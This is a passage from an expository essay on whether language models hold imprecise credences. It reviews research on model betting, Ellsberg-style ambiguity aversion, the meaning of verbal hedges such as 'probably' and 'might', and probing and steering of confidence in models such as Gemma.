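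An imprecise credence would explain bets on either side only when the market's probability lies inside the range. If a model's credence in an event is 0.3 to 0.6 and the market's probability is 45 percent, the model may bet either way. If the market's probability is 20 percent, every probability in the range favours betting on the event. Researchers could therefore plot how often a model's bets contradict its stated probability against the gap between that probability and the market's. If the contradictions occur mainly at small gaps, imprecision or noise could be responsible. Pal and colleagues report that models often bet against predictions they had made with high confidence, which doesn't fit well with either explanation.

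The newest models might do better, since Smolin and Wilder found more agreement in more capable models. But Pal and colleagues found that a model's calibration was a poor predictor of whether it acted on its confidence. The average correlation across their experiments was 0.17, compared with 0.51 for task performance.

Models can also be inconsistent in how they revise their probabilities. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measures how far models' revisions depart from Bayes' theorem. The revisions were nearly Bayesian for some ways of supplying the evidence, but for others the models seemed to use a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often gave better results on the task, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong.

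A model with an imprecise credence can also seem to violate Bayes' theorem if it states only the midpoint of its range. Suppose the range is 0.1 to 0.8 and new evidence is four times as likely if the claim is true. Updating both ends gives about 0.31 to 0.94, with a midpoint of 0.62, whereas updating the old midpoint of 0.45 gives 0.77. A researcher who saw only the midpoints would conclude that the model revised too little. The gap is small for narrower ranges, such as 0.3 to 0.6, where the two results are 0.74 and 0.77. Departures from Bayes' theorem are therefore weak evidence of imprecision unless they are larger when the model's stated ranges are wider.

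### Ellsberg's urns

The best-known evidence that choices can fail to fit any single probability comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who described several thought experiments in 1961. In one, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person chooses between pairs of bets with the same prize:

| Choice | Bet wins if the ball is | Probability of winning |
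|---|---|---|
| First | red | exactly 1/3 |
| First | black | 0 to 2/3 |
| Second | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| Second | black or yellow | exactly 2/3 |

Many people choose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. No single probability function makes both choices best. Red has a probability of 1/3, so preferring red to black means giving black a probability below 1/3, while preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means giving black a probability above 1/3. An agent with a credal set that ranks bets by their lower probability makes both choices, because red has a lower probability of 1/3 against 0 for black, and "black or yellow" has 2/3 against 1/3 for "red or yellow". Economists call a preference for known probabilities ambiguity aversion.

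People differ a good deal in whether their choices fit a range of probabilities or a single one. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in one of three outcomes. Participants knew that one outcome had a probability of 1/3 but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two. The researchers fitted a model that puts a weight *α* on the worst case and the rest on the best case. The best-fitting weights clustered just above 1/2, indicating mild ambiguity aversion on average. This model better explained the choices of 42.9 percent of participants, while a model with one fixed probability for each outcome better explained those of 44.8 percent.

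An agent with a weight near 1/2 bets almost as if its credence were the midpoint of its range, so people whose choices fit the single-probability model could still have had imprecise credences.

### Ambiguity aversion in models

Tak and colleagues gave Qwen3, with reasoning switched on, choices between a gamble with a known 50 percent chance of winning and one with an unknown chance, matched in expected value. They report near-complete ambiguity aversion, meaning a preference for the known odds. By contrast, the same model followed expected value almost exactly when choosing between sure amounts and gambles. Telling the model to feel sad made its preference for known odds slightly stronger. Adding a pattern representing sadness to the network's internal values weakened this preference, especially at high stakes, as studies of people would suggest.

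A model could choose the known gamble every time and still have an exact credence. An agent that gives the unknown gamble the same 50 percent chance of winning as the known one is indifferent between them, so it may always choose the known one. Raising the unknown gamble's payoff would test for this, because an indifferent agent must switch if the unknown gamble pays 110 points and the known one 100. If a model still chose the known gamble when the unknown one paid 150, any single credence it had in winning the unknown gamble would have to be at most 1/3.

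The researcher would also have to let the model bet on either colour. If it could bet on only one, it might suspect that someone had filled the urn with losing balls and have an exact credence of, say, 0.3 that it would win. If the model prefers the known gamble to a sweetened bet on black and to an equally sweetened bet on red, no single probability function explains both choices, assuming the model maximizes expected value.

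Helzner also used urns modelled on Ellsberg's to measure whether changing the temperature affects how closely the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet follow expected utility. The study explicitly doesn't test for ambiguity aversion, because its formula assumes a single probability for each outcome.

### A puzzle in the training text

Ellsberg's urns appear in textbooks, lectures and popular articles, often with the usual answer and an explanation of why people give it. A model may choose the urn with known proportions because it learned from such text that people do. That model would be about as likely to make this choice as one with an imprecise credence, so the choice is weak evidence of imprecise credence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

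Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, give some reason to take this worry seriously. They put classic psychology questions to several generations of models. On questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, more advanced or larger models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the human answer to one question out of six, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. On questions about beliefs, which have a correct answer, more advanced or larger models answered less like people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make preferences more human. Larger models may also remember more of the literature on these puzzles. Either effect would produce an Ellsberg choice without a credal set.

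The answers also depended on the role assigned in the prompt. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers somewhat more rational. That instruction contains no evidence about any urn, so it should not change the model's credences, though it could change how the model acts on them.

A better test would use an unfamiliar setting and vary the width of the range while the midpoint stays at 50 percent. For example, the prompt could describe a batch of 100 sensors, of which inspectors have found some to be working and some to be broken, with the rest still unchecked. The researcher would offer a bet that a random sensor works against tickets with known chances, and find the chance at which the model switches to the ticket. In the table, the third agent puts a weight of 0.6 on the lower probability and 0.4 on the upper one, and the last agent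 has learned to accept slightly worse odds whenever they are known:

| Sensors that may be working | Exact credence of 0.5 | Goes by the lower probability | Weight of 0.6 on the lower probability | Learned liking for known odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 55 | 50 | 45 | 49 | 40 |
| 30 to 70 | 50 | 30 | 46 | 40 |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The switching point falls steadily as the range widens only for agents that respond to the range. The bottom row alone, which resembles the textbook puzzle, does not distinguish the learned liking from a moderate aversion to imprecision.

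The sensor prompt supplies the range, so a model could pass that test by arithmetic, without having an imprecise credence. The researcher would also have to test the restaurant case, where the prompt contains no numbers, and find the switching points for a bet on survival and a bet on closure. Like the two buying prices, these points add up to 100 for an agent with an exact credence that maximizes expected value, and to 70 for a cautious agent with a credence of 0.3 to 0.6. If the sum rose towards 100 as the model read the owner's accounts, and fell again when the model was told that the accounts were false, a learned preference for known odds would not explain the pattern well.

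## Hedging words such as "probably" and "might"

Chatbots usually express uncertainty in words, such as "the restaurant will probably survive" or "it might survive". These words are vague, but a vague word can express an exact credence. If listeners take "probably" to cover anything from 0.55 to 0.85, a speaker whose credence in survival is exactly 0.7 can say "probably" without misleading them. Similarly, someone who has weighed a suitcase at 31 kilograms can call it heavy.

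### Measuring what a vague word means

Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms*, investigated whether a mathematical function could capture the meaning of a word such as "doubtful" or "likely". The function gives every probability a membership value. A value of 1 means that the probability definitely fits the word, and 0 means that it doesn't fit at all. For "probable", psychologists have found the best fit between about 0.6 and 0.75. With illustrative values of roughly that shape, the function might look like this:

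| Speaker's credence | How well "probable" fits | Listener's probability that the speaker has this credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.07 |

The last column is based on the assumptions that the listener initially considers the five credences equally likely and that the speaker is more likely to choose a word the better it fits. After hearing "probable", the listener still considers several credences possible, although the speaker had exactly 0.7 in mind. This spread reflects the listener's uncertainty about the speaker's credence and doesn't make that credence a range.

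The function resembles Lyon's curve for a vague credence, which also gives each probability a degree of membership. But Lyon's curve describes one person's opinion about rain, while the function describes a word. A forecaster with an exact credence and one with a vague credence could both say "probable", and the word's curve would be the same for both.

Surveys that ask people for a single number per phrase give a rougher picture. In one that *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces, the median for "probably" was 70 percent, with a spread of 12.9 points, and the median for "about even" was 50 percent, with a spread of 4.9. The spread for "probably" could arise even if each person had an exact number in mind and people disagreed about which number it was. But individual people's membership functions are also broad for most phrases,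 so the vagueness isn't only disagreement. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) studied 18 expressions by asking people for the best single number, the range of numbers that fits, and the expressions that suit a given number. The three methods agreed closely.

According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), researchers have also treated hedges as thresholds. For example, "probably" could fit any credence above 0.5, and "might" any credence above 0. An agent with a credence of 0.3 to 0.6 can then say that the restaurant might survive, because every function in its credal set gives survival a probability above 0. It can't properly say "probably" or "probably not", because some of the functions are above 0.5 and others below. An agent with an exact credence of 0.45 can say "probably not". So a model that says "might" but rejects both "probably" and "probably not"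 could have an imprecise credence, but it could also have an exact credence of 0.5 or a habit of caution.

### What models take the words to mean

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba on 11 expressions, running from "impossible" to "certain". The researchers asked each model ten times what probability, from 0 to 100, each expression conveys. They compared the answers with a benchmark that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people.

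On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people, and their numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" matched people's almost perfectly. For the other words, the models tended to give higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 percent for models and 37 percent for people. People tend to disagree about this word. Some take it to mean a probability near zero, and others take it to mean one near 50 percent.

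The models may also have inflated negative words such as "unlikely" more than positive ones. The extra inflation averaged about 2.1 points, but the median was 0.9, and the difference wasn't significant when the researchers asked for an explanation along with the number. They call the difference suggestive. If it is real, someone who reads that a side effect is "unlikely" will tend to think it rarer than the model's own number for that word.

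The researchers also checked whether the numbers for opposite words add up to 100. People's numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' to about 96. These shortfalls reflect how people and models use the words, since nothing requires "unlikely" to be exactly as far from 0 as "likely" is from 100. By contrast, if an agent's buying prices for the restaurant's survival and closure add up to 85, the shortfall is evidence about its attitude to the restaurant.

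Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more stable from one run to the next, but for "possible", the answers of several of the stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, varied much more. These models may have read the word differently in different runs, as different people do, although the researchers haven't tested whether the answers fall into two groups. Some smaller models misunderstood the task. In one run, GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1 percent because it had estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

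### From a number to a word and back

In the same study, the researchers tested whether each model uses the words consistently. They gave the model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that describes that probability. In a separate query, they gave it that word or phrase and asked for a number. If a model turned 72 into "likely" and "likely" into 75, its error was 3 points. They did this 150 times per model.

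A model that always answered 50 would be wrong by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average error, at 4.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 6.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 6.6. Four models did worse than the constant answer: GPT-5.4 nano, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen. For Mistral 7B, the researchers couldn't distinguish the result from chance.

Some error is unavoidable because a model has fewer words than there are numbers. If it ends up with only *k* different numbers, the smallest possible average error is 25/*k* points. GPT-5.5 used 15 different numbers, so its minimum was about 1.7 points, and most of its 4.5-point average error came from using words inconsistently. That error is still small compared with the range of probabilities that people take "probably" to mean.

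A strong model can therefore use a word almost as a code for a number, which is a good reason not to infer an imprecise credence from a vague word. But the test covers only words on their own, so it doesn't show that a model that writes "the restaurant will likely survive" assigns survival a probability of about 75 percent.

### The confidence behind each hedge

A model might use "perhaps" only when it is nearly sure, which would mislead people but still be consistent. To find out whether models use hedges consistently in their own way, Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, worked out how confident each of 13 models was when it used each hedge. They used 11 question sets, including obscure facts about people and films, science exams and reading comprehension tests.

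They measured confidence by sampling consistency. For each answer, they sampled 20 more replies to the same question and had another model judge whether each reply agreed with every sentence in the original answer. If *x* is 0 for a reply that agrees, 1 for one that contradicts the sentence and 0.5 for one that does neither, the confidence in the sentence is:

$$\text{conf}(s)=1-\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}x_k$$

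Suppose a model answers that David Fincher probably directed *Fight Club*. If 16 of 20 other replies agree, three name someone else and one doesn't address the question, the confidence is 1 − 3.5/20, or 0.825. For each model, set of questions and hedge, Liu and Cohan averaged the confidence of the sentences that used the hedge. They kept only hedges that the model had used at least ten times, and treated sentences with no hedge as a separate category.

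Within one set of questions, the averages were fairly stable. When Liu and Cohan used them to predict the confidence of new sentences with the same hedge, the average error for each model was between 0.08 and 0.16. When they took the averages from one set and predicted sentences in another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The figures for Qwen3-32B show how far a word can drift:

| Hedge | Obscure facts (PopQA) | Short, hard questions (SimpleQA) | Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | Science exams (SciQ) |
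|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

This model's answers are more consistent when it says "possibly" on a science exam than when it says "probably" about an obscure film. A reader would need to know what kind of question the model was answering to translate its hedges into probabilities.

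The averages for different hedges were also close together. On the obscure facts, the average confidence for the six common hedges that Liu and Cohan list for Qwen3-32B ranged only from 0.50 to 0.66, while the confidence of individual sentences with the same hedge typically varied by 0.13 to 0.18. Larger models used each hedge more consistently but didn't separate the hedges any better. Telling four of the models that they had excellent insight into their own confidence brought the averages even closer together.

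Liu and Cohan ranked each model's hedges by confidence in every set of questions and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median agreement over the 13 models was 0.77. When they left out sentences without a hedge, agreement fell for 11 of the models, and the median dropped to 0.39. For Gemini 3 Flash, agreement fell from 0.76 to 0.03. Much of the original agreement was therefore due to models being more consistent when they don't hedge.

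### Do models hedge consistently in their own sense?

These results count strongly against a fixed private scale, on which "probably" would stand for about the same confidence everywhere. They don't rule out a weaker relationship between hedges and confidence, since whether a model hedges at all is informative and some pairs of hedges keep their order. For Qwen3-32B, "probably" had a higher average than "might" on 10 of the 11 sets of questions, by 4 to 32 points. "Probably" and "likely" were within a few points of each other almost everywhere, so small errors could reverse them. A list full of near-synonyms will produce low rank agreement even if the model clearly distinguishes strong hedges from weak ones.

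People also show this drift between sets of questions. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was common. A model may similarly use "possibly" to mean that it is less sure than usual for that kind of question. Its hedges would then be useful to a reader who knew how hard the questions were.

Sampling consistency can also be higher than credence, because an agent may give its best guess every time. An average consistency of 0.96 for answers hedged with "probably" could therefore come from such an agent hedging sensibly, or from hedging without any reason.

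Some of the hedging was clearly unwarranted. Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks was "likely" carbon dioxide, and none of its other replies contradicted this. The prompt probably explains the hedge, because Liu and Cohan told the models to convey their uncertainty by hedging. They also switched off the models' reasoning where they could, so the results may not hold for models that reason before they answer.

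Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, judged hedges by how often the answers containing them are right, rather than by sampling consistency. They first compiled a table of 115 expressions with the numbers that people attach to them. Scoring GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems with this table gave an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing, so answers that would sound surer to people were wrong slightly more often. They then used data on which answers were correct to learn a value for each hedge, and the AUROC rose to about 0.6. Values learned from one model's answers also worked moderately well on other models, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.72 on science questions.

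Their best-known comparison gives "very likely" a value of 0.355 for GPT-4o and 0.853 for people, and "likely" a value of 0 for GPT-4o and 0.655 for people. All the published GPT-4o values are whole multiples of 1/31, from 0 for "likely" to 1 for "absolutely certain", which suggests that they are ranks or rescaled scores rather than probabilities. The 0 for "likely" therefore probably doesn't mean that GPT-4o is never right when it uses the word. The comparison may still show that GPT-4o orders its hedges strangely, with "very likely" well below "I think", but it doesn't show how sure the model is when it uses them.

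Hedging can also follow convention alone. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports how often small models that were not trained on human feedback used phrases of uncertainty. A model trained on classical Chinese texts hedged at a rate of 8.3 percent on questions that its training texts covered and only 3.5 percent on questions that they didn't. The texts are full of courtesies such as "This foolish minister does not know", which the model had learned to reproduce. None of the English, Japanese or Chinese models hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. The samples were small, and models of this size reveal little about modern chatbots, but the results show that a model's hedging can be unrelated to what it knows.

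### Training a model to hedge

Developers can also create such a link deliberately. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had each of three open models answer 5,654 questions about obscure facts, sampling ten answers per question. They measured how consistent each answer was with the others and added a matching hedge. For example, they marked an answer "likely" if its consistency was between 0.55 and 0.70, and "certain" if it was above 0.90. They then trained each model on its own hedged answers, which didn't require knowing which answers were right.

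They scored the results by comparing how sure each answer sounds with how consistent it is. An answer that sounds 95 percent sure but has a consistency of 35 percent scores 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. They averaged the scores so that every level of consistency counted equally, so hedges unrelated to consistency score about 0.5. One of the models, OLMo2 13B, scored 0.52 before training and 0.58 when prompted to express uncertainty. After training, it scored 0.78. On two question sets it hadn't trained on, it scored 0.76 and 0.77. The answers changed little, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

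The exact words didn't matter. When Eikema and colleagues used a different list, with "maybe" and "good chance" instead of "possible" and "quite likely", the score was 0.80. A version of the model that gave a number scored 0.81. The researchers chose the hedges, and the model learned to use them through training. Hedging is therefore a learned habit, but the hedges still carry information about how much the model's answers vary.

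Even if a model hedges out of habit, its hedges can be evidence about whatever the habit tracks. Here the habit tracks sampling consistency, so a "might" from the trained model is good evidence that its other replies would differ. But it is almost no evidence that the model's credence is imprecise rather than precise (the likelihood ratio is about 1), because an agent with an exact credence could have any level of consistency.

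Using consistency as a measure of credence also caused a problem in the trained models. OLMo2 13B called its own answer "impossible" on about a third of the test questions, because the researchers had assigned that word to any answer with a consistency of at most 0.1. It is contradictory to name a film's director and then say it is impossible that he directed it. A person with ten equally plausible candidates in mind would call the answer a guess.

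### Whether hedges carry width

An imprecise credence has a position and a width. The psychologists measured how well a whole range of probabilities fits each word, but the researchers who put numbers on models' hedges used one number for each hedge or answer. A single number can capture only the position. "About even" and "no idea" might both get 50 percent, but they seem to describe different states, the first suited to a fair coin and the second to the coin of unknown bias. If a model's hedges conveyed width, it would use different phrases for the two coins even when its best single number was the same.

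The coins are too familiar for a good test, since a model could have learned the standard descriptions from philosophy texts. A researcher could instead describe a crate of 100 tulip bulbs that will each flower red or white, with records for some of the bulbs and not for others, and ask how likely a random bulb is to be red. The prompt would tell the model to answer in words only. The table shows what two kinds of model might reply:

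| Records | Range for red | Hedges by position only | Hedges by position and width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 red, 50 white | exactly 0.5 | "about even" | "about even" |
| None | 0 to 1 | "about even" | "no idea" |
| 80 red, 20 white | exactly 0.8 | "likely" | "likely" |
| 60 red, 40 unrecorded | 0.6 to 1 | "likely" | "likely, but it's hard to be sure" |

To score the test, the researcher would show a reader only the model's phrase and ask which of two crates with the same midpoint it described. Suppose the model calls the fully recorded crate "about even" in 90 of 100 sessions and "hard to say" in the other 10, but calls the unrecorded crate "about even" in 30 and "hard to say" in 70. A reader who guesses the recorded crate for "about even" and the unrecorded crate for "hard to say" will be right in 160 of 200 cases, or 80 percent. If the phrases gave no information about width, the reader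 would be right half the time. The researcher would also have to ask for a single number in separate sessions, to check that the model doesn't think one colour is more common.

A model's choice between a word and a number could also be informative. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, people often use words for vague information, usually from sparse or unreliable observations, and numbers for precise information, such as the failure rates of equipment parts. A model free to choose might likewise give a percentage for the crate with full records and a phrase for the crate without any. Studies remove this choice when they require models to hedge or to give a number.

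*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) lists phrases for subjective uncertainty, such as "No idea, sorry", separately from phrases for universal uncertainty, such as "There's too much uncertainty to give a confident answer". This distinction is close to the one needed here, but a speaker with a wide credence could use either kind of phrase. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, the models gave "even chance" almost exactly the same number every time and varied most on "possible". They therefore have both exact and vague phrases for the middle of the scale, which a model would need in order to use hedges to convey how wide its credence is. The study doesn't show whether they choose between those phrases according to the evidence.

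The existing methods could be adapted to measure width. A researcher would have to look at the spread of consistency as well as Liu and Cohan's average, because the average is the same for a hedge that always goes with a consistency of 0.5 and one that goes with 0.1 and 0.9 equally often. But the spread would only describe how much consistency varies from question to question. To measure width, the researcher would need questions for which the right range is known, like the crates. The training method of Eikema and colleagues could then teach a model to say "no idea" whenever the records are missing. Its hedges would convey width on such questions, but they wouldn't be evidence about its credence about the restaurant.

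A model that passed the tulip test without such training could also have an exact credence. Like the agent that treats every bias of the unknown coin as equally likely, it could give red a credence of exactly 0.5 and still truthfully say that it has no idea how many bulbs are red. To tell such a model from one with a range, the researcher would have to compare what it says with how it bets. Suppose a model says "about even" for one crate and "no idea" for another, and its buying prices for red and white add up to 100 points for each crate. The model then describes good and poor evidence differently, but its bets fit an exact credence of 0.5 for both crates. If the prices for the second crate added up to only 60, and loss aversion and suspicion of the trader didn't explain the difference, "no idea" would be a sign of a range that also affects what the model does.

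## What inside the model produces a confidence report

A model's stated confidence might reflect an inner state or only a verbal habit. Researchers can partly check which by looking at the numbers inside the network. This requires full access, which mostly limits them to models with public parameters, such as Google's Gemma.

As a network processes text, each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can train a probe to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model's answer is right, and then test the probe on new questions. If the probe does well, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Steering tests whether it does. Researchers take the average activations when the model is confident and subtract the average when it isn't. They add this difference, called a direction, to the activations while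 the model handles new questions. If the model's behaviour changes, that behaviour depends on something the direction captures.

### Confidence and the choice to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers at Google DeepMind asked GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured confidence in two ways, from token probabilities and from the ten confidence labels. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline, and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. GPT-4o declined 56.6 percent of the time. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline far better than the questions' difficulty, topic or wording did.

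Stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but adding it to token probabilities improved predictions of abstention in all four models. The two measures correlated at about 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma 3, probes on the activations just before the answer explained 39 percent of the variance in stated confidence and 58 percent of the variance in token-based confidence. The researchers conclude that both measures only partly reflect a richer internal state.

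They also told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. When GPT-4o's token-based confidence was 80 percent, it was equally likely to answer or decline at a threshold of about 46 percent. General caution explains this pattern better than a credence that runs from 0.46 upwards, with the model going by the lower end. The formula that the researchers fitted to GPT-4o's choices predicts that even at 100 percent confidence, it would be equally likely to answer or decline at a threshold of about 82 percent. An agent that was certain of its answer should give it at any threshold.

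Steering had a large effect on how often Gemma 3 declined to answer. It declined 28.2 percent of the time without steering, 66.5 percent under the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0 percent under the strongest push towards high confidence. However, the steering direction came from comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its best option to declining with questions where the preference was slight. The direction may therefore represent a preference for answering over declining rather than confidence in the answer.

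The researchers attribute 67 percent of the effect to a shift of token probability from the declining option to the real answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gemma always gave its most probable option and so declined exactly when the declining option was the most probable. Any steering that moved enough probability away from that option would have reduced abstention, whatever the shift represented.

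### Readiness to stand by an answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) avoided part of this problem by measuring confidence before the model knew that it could abstain. In the first phase, the model answers a question and then states its confidence in a separate query. In the second, it sees the question and its answer again, without the confidence figure, and decides whether to show the answer to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". The design resembles experiments in which a rodent smells a mixture of odours, chooses a side based on which odour is stronger, and then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again.

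Kumaran tested four models that answered directly (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) and four that reasoned first (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3 in its reasoning mode). The questions ranged from obscure facts to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

For each measure of confidence, Kumaran computed one AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones and another for separating answers that the model later stood by from those it withheld. The gap is the second minus the first. For stated confidence, the table uses the ten labels:

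| | Stated confidence | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Separating right from wrong, models that answer directly | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| Median gap, models that answer directly | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| Median gap, models that reason first | +0.16 | −0.03 |

Stated confidence predicted the model's later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while token probabilities predicted both about equally well. The contrast is less clear for models that reason first, because their token probabilities are often close to 0 or 1 by the time they answer. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make for these models.

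Stated confidence can still be a credence even if it predicts a model's decisions better than it predicts whether the model's answers are right. Suppose an agent's credences in its answers are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, equally often, and are perfectly calibrated. It reports them honestly and withholds every answer below 0.5. Its reports predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but they separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.75, because some answers at 0.8 are wrong and some at 0.2 are right. The gap between the two AUROCs is 0.25, about as large as the largest one that Kumaran found with the labels.

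Kumaran recognizes this and adds another test. For the models that answer directly, he worked out how much confidence each model usually states at a given token probability and subtracted that from the confidence it stated on each question. If a model usually states 80 percent when the token probability is 0.7, but states 60 percent for one question, the remainder is −20 points. With the labels, the remainders predicted abstention in all eight combinations of model and question set, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.77. They hardly predicted correctness, with a median AUROC of 0.49. When he instead removed from the token probabilities what they shared with stated confidence, the remainder still predicted correctness, with a median AUROC of 0.69.

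He concludes that stated confidence is partly a signal of readiness to commit to an answer. He argues that if it were only a noisy estimate of being right, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither the decision nor correctness. That holds only if the errors enter when the model states its number. If they are already in the model's internal estimate, and both the number and the decision depend on that estimate, the errors will predict the decision but not correctness. For example, a model whose internal estimate is too high for geography questions would state high confidence in its answers and commit to them, without being right any more often. Its stated confidence would still report a credence, though a mistaken one.

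Changing the consequences of an error would help to separate the two accounts. A credence in an answer shouldn't fall because a mistake would be embarrassing, but readiness to stand by the answer should. Readiness does depend on the instructions. With the usual second-phase prompt, which advised that it is "better to be safe than sorry", GPT-4o withheld 72 percent of its answers to the obscure factual questions. Without that warning, it withheld 35 percent. Kumaran collected stated confidence before the model saw either prompt, so we can't tell from his data whether the warning would also have lowered it. A researcher could test this by putting the warning before the question about confidence.

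Either account counts against the idea that stated confidence is only a verbal habit, because the number the model gives in one query predicts its decision in another query that doesn't contain the number. Question difficulty doesn't explain the link, since controlling for it made almost no difference on the factual questions, where Kumaran had a measure of difficulty.

### Probing and steering Gemma

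In Gemma 4, Kumaran recorded the activations at the token immediately after the model's answer, before the prompt mentioned abstaining. Earlier work had found that this position helps produce stated confidence. A probe at this token predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, about 0.12 higher than the three confidence measures combined. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, no better than the confidence measures. The two probes used almost unrelated directions. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, the abstention probe reached only 0.68, so most of the signal arose later.

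Along the direction that best predicted the decision, the 2,000 questions fell into two clumps. The smaller one held 15.7 percent of them, close to the 15.3 percent of answers the model withheld. If the clumps are real, the internal state looks more like a yes-or-no verdict than a probability, which could take many values in between. But a probe with thousands of inputs can push two groups apart on the questions it was trained on, so the clumps are convincing only if they also appear on questions it hasn't seen. The AUROC figures don't have this weakness because Kumaran tested each probe on questions left out of its training.

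To steer the model, he built one direction from the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest, and another in the same way from token probabilities. Because the two directions partly overlapped, he removed the shared part from each and added what remained to the activations while Gemma 4 decided whether to stand by its answer.

Pushing Gemma 4 towards low stated confidence made it withhold more answers. Pushing it the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because it withheld few answers to begin with. Pushing along the direction for token probabilities also changed whether it withheld answers. Something specific to stated confidence therefore influences what Gemma 4 does, although a push of the same size in a random direction would be a useful control. Kumaran didn't try to separate the two directions in Gemma 3, where they were close, with a similarity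 of about 0.80 on a scale where 1 means identical.

### Can a model describe its own answers?

One possible source of a reported range is the variation among a model's answers to the same question. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether models can describe this variation without first seeing it. For example, if a model would answer Paris in about 75 percent of repeated runs and Toulouse or Marseille in the rest, an ideal reply would say that it is 75 percent sure of Paris but that the answer could also be Toulouse or Marseille.

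The SelfReflect score tests whether a summary contains the same information as 50 sampled answers. The test hides a word in a fresh answer, and a second model guesses it twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the samples. The closer the two sets of guesses, the lower and better the score. In 94.2 percent of cases, a full summary scored better than one that left out some possibilities. The scores matched human judgments almost as closely as those judgments matched one another.

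The researchers put 1,000 questions from each of three factual question sets to 16 open models. The table gives the average scores for three of the larger ones, multiplied by 1,000:

| Model | Gives its most likely answer | Lists the possible answers | Reasons, then lists them | Summarizes 20 of its own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
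| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

A single answer usually described the variation in a model's answers better than the model's own description did. A single answer works well because these models often gave the same answer every time, and then no other summary is better. Models described the variation well when they could read 20 of their own samples, so they were able to describe it but lacked access to the information without the samples. Four models trained to reason did no better.

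The failures went in both directions. When Qwen2.5 72B reasoned before summarizing, its summary offered several answers on 36 percent of questions even though its samples all agreed. This looks like a habit of mentioning alternatives. A chatbot that did the same with probabilities would give a range for the restaurant even if its single-figure estimates were nearly the same in every run.

A range in a single reply therefore probably doesn't accurately summarize how such a model's answers vary. Newer models may be better at this. Kirchhof and colleagues treat the distribution of a model's answers as its subjective uncertainty. But the frequency of an answer needn't equal a degree of belief, so the result leaves open whether models have credences.

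### Unknown answers and unknowable ones

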